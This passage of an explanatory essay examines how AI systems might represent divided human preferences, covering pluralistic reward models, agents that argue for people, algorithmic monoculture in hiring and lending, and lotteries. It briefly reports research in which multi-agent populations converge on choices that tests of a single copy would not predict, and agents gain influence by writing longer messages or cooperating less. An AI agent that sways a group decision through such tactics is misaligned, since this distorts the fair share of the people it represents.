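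Learning the spread of people's preferences might work better. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. In one version, the answer explained 89 percent of the variation in scores when raters judged only helpfulness and 77 percent when they judged only harmlessness. The figure fell to 53 percent when the data mixed the two standards without labels, so the method detected a disagreement that was not marked in the data. A system could hand over cases with wide ranges, though the experiment did not test that use.

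Current models rarely change their approach when a question calls for it. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 91 prompts in which values conflicted, people legitimately disagreed or important information was missing. Only 13.7 percent of responses recognised the problem and dealt with it suitably, for instance by asking a question, setting out several positions or referring the matter to someone with authority. Counting partial successes, the rate was 27.2 percent. Bao and colleagues designed the prompts to illustrate this weakness, so the rates don't describe everyday use.

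For a decision that everyone must share, each person could instead have an AI agent argue for them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, where 746 people each tried three ways of dividing a budget between AI safety priorities: joining a discussion themselves, having an agent interview them and speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. They preferred the agents to the single AI, and most preferred taking part directly to either. The agents closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness.

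These ratings describe how fair the process felt. In 5,947 further discussions, all between agents representing simulated people, an agent had more influence when it was instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large the least, so a person's share of the decision could depend on which model their agent used.

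Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) question the search for the right aggregate in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. In their view, societies work because they have ways of resolving conflicts despite lasting disagreement, not because their members share values, and an attempt to align everyone may end with one group imposing its values on the others. For the two patients, this shifts attention from the 70/30 split to who set the rule, whether the losing side had a say, and how a patient can appeal. A deterministic rule can do well on all three, and may be easier to challenge than a lottery because everyone can predict its decisions.

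### When every copy makes the same mistake

Using one system everywhere also concentrates errors on the same people. Suppose each lender wrongly turns down 10 percent of good applicants. If the lenders make their mistakes independently, a good applicant who tries five of them has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being refused by all five. If they all use the same deterministic model, the chance is 1 in 10, because the model gives the same answer each time. The average number of wrong refusals is the same in both cases, at 0.5 per good applicant.

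Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists correlated failures among the dangers of widely used AI agents. Hedden and Raghavan trace the most prominent moral objection to Kathleen Creel and a series of co-authors, who worry about people whom every employer or lender excludes. An employer that is arbitrarily biased against graduates of a certain college does limited harm because they can apply elsewhere, but they lose that option if every employer uses a system with the same bias. According to Jain and colleagues, over 60 percent of the hundred largest American companies use the same supplier of automated hiring tools.

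Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared system can't leave more people without a job if the number of jobs is fixed. With three candidates and two jobs, exactly one candidate gets no job, whether or not the two firms share a ranking. If we know nothing about how the rankings will turn out, each candidate's risk is one third either way. The lender example differs because the number of loans can vary.

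As with jobs, the majority-follower doesn't reduce the number of patients who receive a kidney, but it changes which patients do. We also know in advance which patients it will reject. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared system is more likely to shut out a whole group if every available system is extremely biased against some group, but they note that a single system may make discrimination easier to find and correct.

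Monoculture can also lower the overall quality of decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that two firms can each gain by switching to a more accurate shared algorithm but end up worse off when both switch. In their model, the firms take turns in a random order, and each hires the best remaining candidate on its list.

An invented example shows how this happens. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 points to a firm. Each firm's own ranking is correct 50 percent of the time, and the shared algorithm's ranking is correct 53 percent of the time. Otherwise, the ranking is a random shuffle. The table gives the average value of the candidate a firm hires.

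| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 6.35 | 6.31 |
| Firm uses the shared algorithm | 6.47 | 6.33 |

Each firm does better with the shared algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, they average 6.33 points, compared with 6.35 if both had kept their own rankings. The average is lower because both firms overlook the same person, whereas with separate rankings the firm that hires second can sometimes pick up a good candidate whom the other overlooked.

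The loss in this example is tiny, and it disappears once the algorithm is correct more than about 54 percent of the time. The proof shows that such losses are possible but doesn't show that they are common or large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) uses another model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare, though it leaves open whether other models would give a different result. Hedden and Raghavan add that one system could combine many different algorithms and do at least as well as using them separately, but they are unsure whether this is practical. Combining them would also require algorithms that make different mistakes, and language models often agree with one another where people disagree.

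Lotteries can spread the remaining errors. When Jain and colleagues simulated more than two decision-makers, the share of people whom all of them rejected fell by more than 20 percent under the partial lottery, while expected utility fell by about 2 percent. Each decision-maker has to hold its own lottery, since a shared draw would exclude the same people everywhere.

Adding more copies of one model may make the group's choices more extreme. If each copy independently chooses the younger patient 60 percent of the time, a majority vote among 101 copies does so about 98 percent of the time. Letting the copies influence one another can produce a similar result. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated populations of agents that met in pairs and earned points for choosing the same word, using choice probabilities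 taken from four language models.

In populations based on GPT-4o, one of two words won 63 percent of the time in the smallest groups shown and every time in the largest. Across models and words, the group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000. In some populations, the agents settled on the word they had individually been less likely to choose, so a test of one copy would not have predicted the choice of a large group. The game rewards agreement, so some convergence was inevitable, and agents with no reason to coordinate might behave differently.

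### Choosing the comparison target

The right comparison target depends on what a researcher wants to know. The last column of the table applies each target to a model that always saves the younger patient. In the population it is compared with, answers split 70/30 and each member has a response stability of 86 percent.

| Question | Comparison target | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model more decided than a person? | One person, asked the same question repeatedly | An effect of 1.00, against 0.72 for someone who leans the same way |
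| Does the model favour what most people favour? | The majority's choice in each scenario | Full agreement, with an effect equal to the majority benchmark of 1.00 |
| Does the model reproduce the range of people's answers? | The distribution of answers | A distance of 30 points, or 22 after removing choice noise |
| What would change if the model took over the decisions? | The outcomes of the current human system | 30 of 100 kidneys go to different patients, if 100 such people now decide one case each |
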